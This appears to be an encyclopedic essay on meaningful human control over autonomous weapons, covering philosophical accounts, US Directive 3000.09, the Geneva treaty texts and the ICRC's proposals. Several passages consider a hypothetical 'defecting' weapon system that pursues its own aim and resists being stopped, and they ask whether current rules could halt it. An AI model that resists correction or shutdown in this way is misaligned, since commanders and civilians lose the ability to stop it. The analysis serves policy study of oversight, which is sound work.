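In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to give the phrase the theory it lacked. They started from the philosophical question of when a person has enough control over an action to be morally responsible for it. Fischer and Ravizza had answered that the process behind the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia fails the first condition if he sees a good reason to go out and help a stranger but his phobia stops him. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second condition because the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied the same two ideas to a weapon together with its designers, operators and procedures.

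The condition about reasons is called "tracking". It requires a system under meaningful human control to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test, taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, is how the system would respond if circumstances were different. If children were at the target, the system would have to register them, and if there were none, it would have to register none. If the facts gave the people behind it a reason to change the plan, its behaviour would have to change too.

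A system can give the right answers and still fail this test. Researchers trained an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in their photographs. But it had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The ownership condition becomes "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both its capabilities and possible effects, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

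Some critics of autonomous weapons require an operator to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions do not, and a weapon that meets them is not necessarily a good one. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, and it does what the commander wants, they count it as under meaningful human control. The attack is still a crime, but the person to blame is easy to identify.

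### Three kinds of limit

A commander can order a crew to keep a weapon within certain limits, but cannot order it to "track moral reasons". *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes three ways to reduce the uncertainty an autonomous weapon creates.

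Armies can limit the weapon itself by restricting what it may attack, how far it may travel, how long it may search and how powerful its warhead is. They can also build in a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.

Users of an autonomous weapon can control its environment by using it only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians away. At sea they can declare an exclusion zone, and on land they can put up barriers and warning signs. Militaries already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air-defence systems.

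The third lever is human supervision. According to the study, people do worse as supervisors than in an active role, and if an operator merely rubber-stamps a machine's choice, the weapon may be an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

According to the study, most uses will probably need all three levers, in proportions that vary with the weapon, the setting and the user. It says users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. The study accepts that a weapon that attacks only objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the other limits make its effects certain enough. It says weapons that target people are likely to need greater human involvement in all circumstances, because a person's legal status can change in a moment, for example when a soldier surrenders.

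### Both accounts applied to one munition

The radar-hunting munition in the earlier example searches a fixed square of five kilometres for 20 minutes. Its crew limits the weapon by loading the signals of a single type of air-defence radar and programming it to destroy itself if it finds nothing. To control the environment, planners check recent images for homes and hospitals near likely radar sites, but putting up warning signs behind enemy lines is impractical. For supervision, an operator watches video and can abort the dive unless the enemy jams the link.

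The limits on the weapon and its surroundings might be enough without the operator in an empty desert, but probably not on the edge of a town. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that an army expecting jamming must rely more on the other kinds of limit. It might choose a narrower target profile or a shorter search.

Tracking gives a way to check whether those limits are adequate. The commander wants to destroy an enemy radar without killing people nearby out of proportion to its value. A good target profile would prevent a strike on an airport's weather radar, but it wouldn't protect a bus that stopped beside the enemy radar, because the munition detects only radar signals. It also wouldn't prevent a strike if friendly troops captured the radar while it was still transmitting, even though the commander would no longer have a reason to attack. Like the classifier that detected snow, the munition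 responds to something that usually accompanies the right target.

The munition can still pass if the people around it make up for this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers can arrange the environment so that difficult cases do not arise, as when a road authority gives driverless cars a separate lane. For the munition, that means choosing a place and time where buses and friendly troops will not appear, or keeping a link that lets someone call off the strike. The three levers are therefore ways of achieving tracking. Tracing adds a question that a list of limits can leave out, which is whether the officer who orders the launch knows that the munition will attack any matching signal, whoever now holds the radar.

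The accounts disagree about a commander who knowingly sends the munition against a radar on the roof of a block of flats. In the philosophers' sense, the weapon is under control because its behaviour follows the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. In the SIPRI–ICRC approach, the attack fails the standard for human control because the commander has ignored the legal limits on where such a weapon may be used.

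A defecting system would fail the tracking condition by definition, because it pursues an aim that its commanders did not give it. Tracking is therefore more relevant to disobedience than most of the legal proposals, which presuppose that a weapon will obey. But the condition does not provide a way to check whether a system meets it. Commanders would need to know how the system would behave in situations they have not tested, including one in which they order it to stop.

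### Objections and replies

The most common complaint about the phrase is that it is vague enough for opponents to agree on. Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. One takes it to require a person's approval of every action, another an operator who can veto, and the third nothing beyond the original programming. Each could agree to the phrase and still build what it had already planned. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase could be an "empty platitude" that appeared to settle the problem. The Swedish defence researcher Eklund concluded in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the concept was not yet defined well enough to base regulation on.

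Article 36 replied that the phrase was meant to start a negotiation about the necessary elements, not to replace one. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) said the phrase's "constructive ambiguity" makes dialogue easier and avoids the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. Crootof herself thinks the vagueness may be a strength. States often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later, as they did with the right to life. Two existing limits on new weapons, the bans on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are also imprecise.

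Her own example shows how a vague principle can fall short. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate, and the United States answered that self-deactivating mines were not. The broad rule did not settle the dispute, and the states that wanted to ban the mines wrote a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States has not joined. A vague principle is easier to adopt, but someone must still write the details, and in Geneva every state would have to accept them.

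Another objection is that a strict test would rule out many weapons nobody wants to ban. Horowitz and Scharre, quoted by Crootof, pointed out that people have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They consider a fighter pilot to have meaningful control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, even though the pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers. Crootof adds that too strict a rule could make war more dangerous for civilians. If it led a commander to use a piloted bomber instead of a precise guided weapon, the attack might need more explosive force and kill more bystanders. She would therefore make the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution the minimum standard, and reject any definition of control that increased the risk to soldiers or civilians. Article 36's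 minimum standard concerns the quality of the human decision, so a weapon could meet one standard and fail the other.

This objection works well against the academics' 2014 conditions but less well against the more flexible proposals. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but it chooses where the shell will land at most a few minutes later. Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that warships use automatic anti-missile guns, and that people defend them by pointing to the operator's understanding of the sensors and control over where and when the guns run. If the requirement for an abort command becomes stricter as a weapon's range and search time increase, both the shell and the gun can meet the standard. However, this version of meaningful human control no longer guarantees that someone can stop every attack.

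Lawyers also object that control is not itself a rule of humanitarian law, which regulates whom an army attacks and how much harm it expects to cause. Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools. Some people treat meaningful control as a principle of good design that helps armies obey existing rules. Others want a separate rule, under which a weapon without such control would be illegal even if an army could use it lawfully in every other respect. Horowitz and Scharre list three problems that a separate rule might solve: nobody may be accountable when a weapon fails, people may lose moral responsibility for killing, and an uncontrollable weapon may attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it.

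Crootof doubts that the phrase can solve the accountability problem. A well-trained operator could launch a well-tested weapon on good information, and the weapon could still do something that would be a war crime if a person did it deliberately. Because nobody acted wilfully, no criminal court could convict anyone. She proposes a system of "war torts" that would make states liable for compensation.

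Supporters of a separate rule reply that the law's duties fall on people, so it already implies some human judgement about each attack. They argue that a programmer cannot fulfil that duty in advance for every future battle. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) adds that disarmament treaties already prohibit several weapons that lack human control, and that other branches of law use control as a threshold for liability. The objection does show that no explicit rule yet binds states. Article 36 said the same in 2013, and gave it as a reason to write a treaty.

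### The rival wordings

Governments that avoid the phrase "meaningful human control" rarely reject human control altogether. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons. This wording rules out leaving the use of force entirely to a machine, but a person can exercise judgment once, before launch, and have no influence afterwards. It also sets no minimum, because the appropriate level for some weapons might be very low.

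Britain has used a still looser term, "involvement". According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, Britain's defence AI strategy calls weapons that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable. An operator who presses a button when a computer prompts them is involved, so the words "context-appropriate" have to rule out the token approval that Article 36 had in mind.

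The expert group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. The December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes this as necessary to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Governments that wanted only "judgment" would have to accept "control" as well, while those that wanted a fixed minimum would have to accept that the amount varies with context and that its stated purpose is legal compliance rather than wider ethical concerns.

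In a 2025 background paper on the phrase "meaningful human control", the chair, In den Bosch, asked whether people need direct control or whether indirect control can sometimes be enough. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW Group of Governmental Experts Online Consultations* (2025) responds that the paper implied an example of each, a "kill switch" for direct control and pre-set parameters for indirect control, but defined neither term. A kill switch is of little use if the operator has no time to use it. In den Bosch acknowledged that the usefulness of parameters depends on their quality, and Human Rights Watch added that they become less useful the further ahead someone sets them.

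The organisation also thought that the available control should determine which contexts are acceptable, rather than the context determining how much control people need. It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions had often said armies could use them safely against tanks in a desert, but that armies had repeatedly used them in towns. The same could happen with a radar-hunting munition that an army approved for unsupervised use over empty land.

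Eleven European states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, wrote a 2025 working paper on what they called the "human element", a more general term (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2025). The expert group had used the term in 2019, when it agreed that the human element was important but needed further clarification. The term can cover control, judgement and responsibility, so it is useful as a heading for talks. It would be a weaker legal standard than any of the wordings above because it does not specify what the human has to do.

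Russia has argued for the least demanding wording, in which people keep control over the weapons but each state chooses the forms and methods. Other governments would gain an admission that control is necessary, but they would have no agreed standard for criticising a state that considered its programming to be sufficient control.

| Wording | Who decides how much is enough | Must someone be able to intervene after launch? |
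|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as Article 36 proposed it | States together, by agreeing on its elements | Often, and more so the longer the weapon operates |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The government that uses the weapon | Not necessarily |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Each government, within any measures the states agree | Depends on the context |
| Control in forms left to each state | Each government | Only if that government says so |

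Many advocates of strict rules no longer insist on the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2025) welcomed the draft text's link between legal compliance and "human control and judgement" and asked states to keep it. According to ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, the African Group told the expert group that the substance and standards of control mattered, not the name. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still called for "meaningful human control" in its *Box I* statement (2025), but was willing to start treaty negotiations from the chair's text.

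In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch treats the consequences of lacking control as more important than the term. Digital Watch records that a November 2024 draft prohibited the use of weapons without context-appropriate control and judgement. By January 2026, Human Rights Watch was asking for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack such control. It also wanted states to restore a sentence requiring a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. This requirement is close to the first element on Article 36's 2016 list.

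## United States policy and the 2023 Political Declaration

The United States' preferred wording in Geneva, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons. The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, annotated the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Michael Horowitz, who had proposed a standard for human control with Scharre in 2015, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposes no major new limits. The additions include principles of AI ethics, a flowchart for officials and a working group to guide them through the process.

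### What counts as autonomous

Under the current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Some of these weapons are "operator-supervised", which means they are designed so that an operator can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

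A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. The radar-hunting munition is therefore autonomous, because its crew tells it to look for a type of radar rather than a particular one. A homing missile that finds its target after launch can still be semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. The same missile could therefore fall into either category, depending on how people use it.

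Moving targets make the boundary harder to apply. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group a person selected.

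| Category | Example | Do senior officials review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked | No |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Patriot battery in automatic mode | Not if it only defends against incoming attacks |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Radar-hunting munition without an abort link | Yes |

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

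Many people, including some officials, believe the directive requires a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said in mid-2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not require meaningful human control. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the drafters left the phrase out on purpose. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Horowitz takes this to mean that an accountable person makes an informed decision before the weapon uses force.

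One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile for use where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, finds a target with an image-recognition algorithm and destroys it. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch. Horowitz counts two human judgments, although no person approves the target.

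He also imagines robotic aircraft that a commander sends into a war zone with authority to shoot down enemy bombers. The only human judgment he describes in that case is the commander's when assigning the mission. The directive sets no limit on how remote the human decision can be from the strike. Tan recounts that in 2016 the American mission to the United Nations described the standard as deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. Horowitz expects less autonomy where targets are harder to tell apart. He thinks an autonomous tank, for example, would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrow mission.

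The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this commitment makes some sense for such destructive weapons but would drop "loop" language for other weapons, because the term implies constant supervision that even ordinary guided weapons lack. The US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" for much the same reason.

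### Senior review and testing

The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. For some types, it requires senior officials to review the weapon before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the checks that every American weapon goes through. Three officials must approve the weapon each time, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

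In the first review, officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within intended limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary legal review. In the second review, officials look for evidence from realistic tests. They must confirm that trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

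Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews, as are non-lethal systems that act only against equipment and without physical force, such as jammers. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they target objects and not people. Horowitz justifies this last exemption on the grounds that such defences have existed for decades and the department's usual checks are sufficient for them. However, Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption, and the system had been in service for years before the 2003 shootdowns.

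The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Research, prototypes and experiments come before the first review, so the directive does not restrict them. Tan had seen no report of the United States deploying an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Department of Defense had not directly denied doing so. The Whiplash project, which is developing armed autonomous jet skis, could lead to such weapons.

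Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must be tested, whether or not senior officials review it. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". When engineers later change the software, they must check that they have not weakened critical safety features.

### Ending an attack and keeping control

A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. A timer and a satellite-navigation receiver could keep the radar-hunting munition within these limits, even if the enemy has jammed its radio.

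The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by human error, software faults, jamming, hacking and unexpected situations on the battlefield. "Minimise" here means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The department has to decide what level is acceptable.

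Other provisions concern "unauthorized parties" who interfere with a weapon. Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity proportionate to the harm interference could cause, and the armed services must monitor for new weaknesses after fielding. These rules address outsiders such as enemy hackers. A system that stops following orders without anyone tampering with it is not an unauthorized party in any ordinary sense.

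### From the "governable" principle to the Political Declaration

In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI. The fifth, that AI should be "governable", is the clause most relevant to disobedience. The department promised to design AI capabilities that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 revision of the directive repeats this principle and applies it to AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

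Three weeks after issuing the revised directive, the United States presented other governments with similar wording in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at a summit in The Hague on 16 February 2023. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) records that 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November. The number rose to 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and to 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Endorsing states held their first meeting that March and planned three working groups. China and Russia did not endorse the declaration.

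The Declaration is not legally binding. Its ten measures cover military AI in general, not only weapons. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the November 2023 version. Among other things, states should ensure that their use of AI complies with international law, test systems rigorously and train the people who use them. They should also have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to respond when a deployed system behaves in an unintended way. The Declaration gives disengaging or deactivating the system as an example of a response. The 2020 principle is firmer because it is an outright commitment to being able to disengage or deactivate such systems.

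### How close this comes to a duty to halt a disobedient system

Read literally, the "governable" principle applies to any unintended behaviour, whatever the cause, so it covers a system that keeps operating after being ordered to stop as well as one with a faulty sensor.

However, Horowitz's missile example suggests a much looser reading. He presents the missile as consistent with the directive even though nobody can stop it after launch. It would satisfy the principle only if its short flight could substitute for an off switch, or if "deactivate" could mean refusing to launch more of them. The second reading would have satisfied the commanders who restricted Patriot after the Hornet's loss, but it provides no way to stop a weapon already in the air.

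A halt would also depend on details the directive leaves open. It requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions off, but does not specify how quickly a system must respond, whether the command must work under jamming, or whether the off switch must be separate from the software it stops. The rule about ending attacks that exceed their limits has a similar weakness. A simple timer will enforce it reliably, but a system that pursues its own aim would itself have to stop pursuing that aim.

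Testing for emergent behaviour could expose a system that resists correction, and a demonstration of rapid reprogramming would at least show that engineers can change it. But the directive does not require testers to give a system a reason to continue and then try to stop it. The 2020 principle is also limited because it covers systems that "demonstrate" unintended behaviour, and operators can respond only to behaviour they notice.

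The directive may not cover the kind of software most capable of acting against orders, because it applies only to weapon systems. Tan notes that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation would fit. A program that directs many drones could therefore fall outside the directive, even though each armed drone would be covered. The 2020 principle would still apply to the program, but the senior reviews would not.

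### The changes of 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum also requires military and intelligence agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed".

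This definition covers supervision of a system's whole operation, not just a single attack, and agencies must give priority to research on it. Corrective action need not mean stopping the system. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on. Commanders have good reason to oppose letting a supplier shut down a weapon in battle, but the supplier may know the software better than anyone, and this rule removes one possible way to stop the weapon from outside the chain of command.

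Readers have drawn opposite conclusions about the memorandum as a whole. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes a more "custodial" approach than the administration took in 2025. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (EPIC, 2026) argues that it pays only lip service to rights. The memorandum's effect on weapons depends mostly on what the Pentagon writes into the directive.

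The 90 days ended on 3 September. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on The Washington Post. None was public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available. Also in September, American and Russian diplomats secured the removal of several safeguards from the Geneva text that were similar to those in the directive.

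The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to pursue autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin operating by October 2027.

The Declaration's current status is less clear. The Trump administration does not appear to have publicly withdrawn from or recommitted to it, and the June memorandum does not mention it. Other decisions suggest little enthusiasm for agreements of this kind. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States opposed UN resolutions on military AI in late 2025. A few months later it declined to sign the outcome document of the latest summit in the series that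 began in The Hague.

### The REAIM summits

These summits are called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The 2023 summit in The Hague produced a "Call to Action" that more than 50 countries endorsed, and the 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that more than 60 endorsed. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its document at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

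REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) was meant to put the earlier documents' general principles into practice. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Under the document, states should also share information about their national oversight, but only where this is "consistent with national security". This could help governments learn from one another's reviews, although each can decide what to withhold.

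The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states that had endorsed the document by July. They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, wrote that it was unclear whether there would be another summit.

### The American case against new law, and the replies

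The United States has long preferred voluntary standards to a treaty. Breaking Defense's *‘Not the right time’* (2023) reports that when 33 nations called for a treaty in early 2023, American officials replied that a ban would be premature and too narrow. They wanted non-binding best practices for every military use of AI. In September 2026 the United States still argued that existing law governs these weapons. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that Russia, India and Turkey supported this position, and that the United States had formally approached at least six governments to win their backing.

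The legal argument against a new ban is that it would add little. Under the directive, a weapon that could not comply with the laws of war would fail its legal review. Horowitz regards most of the directive's other requirements as ones any weapon should already meet. On this view, there is no good reason to prohibit an autonomous weapon that an army can use lawfully.

However, existing law does not clearly require designers to make weapons that can be stopped after launch. Commanders must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but they can do nothing once they have launched a missile that has no radio link. Treaty supporters such as Brazil, Ireland and several African states therefore want explicit safeguards for human control.

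American officials also argue that autonomy can protect civilians. The June memorandum describes AI as enabling "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". A weapon that recognises its target more accurately may need a smaller warhead, and a robotic vehicle can hold fire when frightened soldiers would shoot to save themselves.

These benefits are plausible for a single strike, but automation may also let an army carry out more strikes. Suppose precision halves the civilian deaths per strike, but the army makes ten times as many strikes, the increase that CSIS reported for the first day of the Iran war. Civilian deaths would then be five times as high. Precision also doesn't prevent strikes on wrongly chosen targets, such as the building that the missile hit at Minab. Even if autonomy does reduce harm overall, that would justify permitting the weapons that reduce it, but not rejecting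 rules about human control over them.

It has become harder to argue that national policy is sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a policy, but considered the directive inadequate to the ethical, legal and security risks. The organisation became more critical after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude the military had been using. Anthropic would not allow its products to be used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats this rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. However, the dispute was about a supplier's conditions, so it is weaker evidence of how the Pentagon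 applies its own rules.

In October 2026, a congressional watchdog published a report on the Pentagon's AI weapons and other projects, which officials said do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

Congress could make some of the policy harder to change. The Senate's draft defence bill of mid-2026 would have prohibited the military from planning attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment, though it did not define those levels. It also would have required the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, told NOTUS that it would be useful for Congress to put into law the human role in decisions about force. Such a law would bind American forces more firmly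 than a directive that a president can have rewritten in 90 days, but it would not bind other countries' forces.

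## The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons rather than reliance on national policies such as the American directive. It wants states to ban those whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is a neutral humanitarian organisation that helps people caught up in armed conflict and promotes the law that protects them. It was closely involved in creating the Geneva Conventions. In the CCW it is only an observer, so it can propose wording but cannot block a decision. Its influence comes from its legal expertise, its staff in war zones and its record. Frank Sauer, a German security researcher, told Defense One (2021) that the ICRC's positions had greatly affected the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and called its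 new recommendations "potentially game-changing".

In August 2026, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, stressed that the organization was not asking states to ban all autonomous weapons (Larson, 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*).

### The 2021 recommendations

The ICRC had urged states since 2015 to agree on limits on autonomous weapons. In May 2021 its president, Peter Maurer, told diplomats that these limits should take the form of new binding law. The ICRC recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", as well as those designed or used to apply force against people.

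States should regulate all other autonomous weapons through a combination of:

- limits on the types of target, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature
- limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- limits on the situation, such as using it only where there are no civilians
- requirements for effective human supervision, and for timely intervention and deactivation.

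Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the call for new law and this structure, which is a version of the two-tier approach, in which states prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

### Judging a strike in advance

The ICRC holds that the user of an autonomous weapon must judge every possible strike in advance, because the user cannot know exactly what the weapon will strike, or where or when. It adds that this judgement must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes before a strike happens, which nobody can do unless strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

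The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army briefly uses to carry troops. Suppose soldiers board the bus at eight in the morning and ride to the front. At half past eight an enemy commander, correctly judging the bus to be a military objective, launches a munition with a target profile for that model of bus. By ten the soldiers have got off and the bus is taking villagers to market. Its shape, heat and speed still match the profile, so the munition attacks the bus even though it is no longer a military objective.

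Better sensors would not solve this problem, because the munition has identified the bus correctly, but the bus's legal status has changed. An object can become a military objective through its location (a hill that overlooks a road), its use (a hotel that houses troops) or its purpose (a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross). In each case, its status can change within hours. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so their status is much more stable. They also look less like civilian objects. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of a military submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one triggered by the kind of utility truck that soldiers have taken over, which fleeing civilians may also be driving.

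The ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This reduces the risk of hitting a civilian object but does not protect civilians who happen to be near the target, so the ICRC also wants armies to use these weapons only where civilians are absent.

The same reasoning underlies the ICRC's position in the debate over when an "attack" begins. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack that starts at activation, because only then can a person make the assessments the law requires. Similarly, several rules in one of the CCW's own protocols apply from the moment someone lays a mine, not when it explodes.

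Treating strikes separately also affects proportionality. If an army sends munitions against several radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that the army may consider what each strike contributes to the whole operation. If the strikes are not part of one operation, the army must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the civilian harm expected from it.

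### Weapons that people trigger

A person's status can change even faster than that of an object such as a bus. Soldiers are lawful targets until they surrender or until wounds or illness leave them defenceless. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses that protection if the theft is for the enemy, but not if it is to sell them, and no sensor can detect the motive. White flags are also ambiguous. The ICRC notes that the United States and Canada understand them as a wish to negotiate, whereas France and Belgium understand them as surrender.

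The most direct objection to the proposed ban is that enemy soldiers are lawful targets. A mortar crew, for example, may shell a trench without checking whether anyone in it is wounded. One difference is that the crew aims at a defended position, whereas an anti-personnel autonomous weapon could select a wounded soldier as its target. The ICRC adds that swarms of such weapons might leave no survivors if they could not recognise surrender or injury. That could violate the rule against giving "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

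The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. Because this is a judgement about risk, a government might respond by proposing a narrow exception, such as one for a closed military zone. But states have not required proof that a weapon is always unlawful before banning it. They prohibited exploding bullets and blinding lasers to protect soldiers, even though soldiers were lawful targets. In a 1997 treaty, most states banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines. According to the ICRC, weapon treaties balance a weapon's military usefulness against its humanitarian, legal and ethical risks.

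Another argument against the ban, which American officials make, is that precise machines might spare civilians. The ICRC replies that a weapon's technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. If an army could feasibly reduce civilian harm by using another weapon that lets someone intervene before the strike, the law may require it to do so. The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, from October 2023, also warns that governments may be more willing to go to war if the risk appears lower.

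Neither reply shows that machines would make more mistakes than soldiers. The legal case against the machines depends on the fact that target profiles cannot currently capture surrender, injury or intent. It would weaken if engineers built a system that recognised these more reliably than soldiers do. The ICRC's ethical argument would remain, because the ICRC objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes", however accurate those processes are.

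The ban would depend on what triggers the weapon. A munition that homes in on a radar could still be permitted even if it killed the radar's crew, while a sentry gun that detects people by heat and fires by itself would be illegal. At a press briefing summarised by UN Geneva (2026), Gisel acknowledged that autonomous defences on ships had already caused casualties among combatants, but said there was no confirmed evidence that anyone had used fully autonomous weapons to target people. A journalist asked about three civilians allegedly killed by an AI-guided weapon in Ukraine, but neither Gisel nor the UN official beside him could comment.

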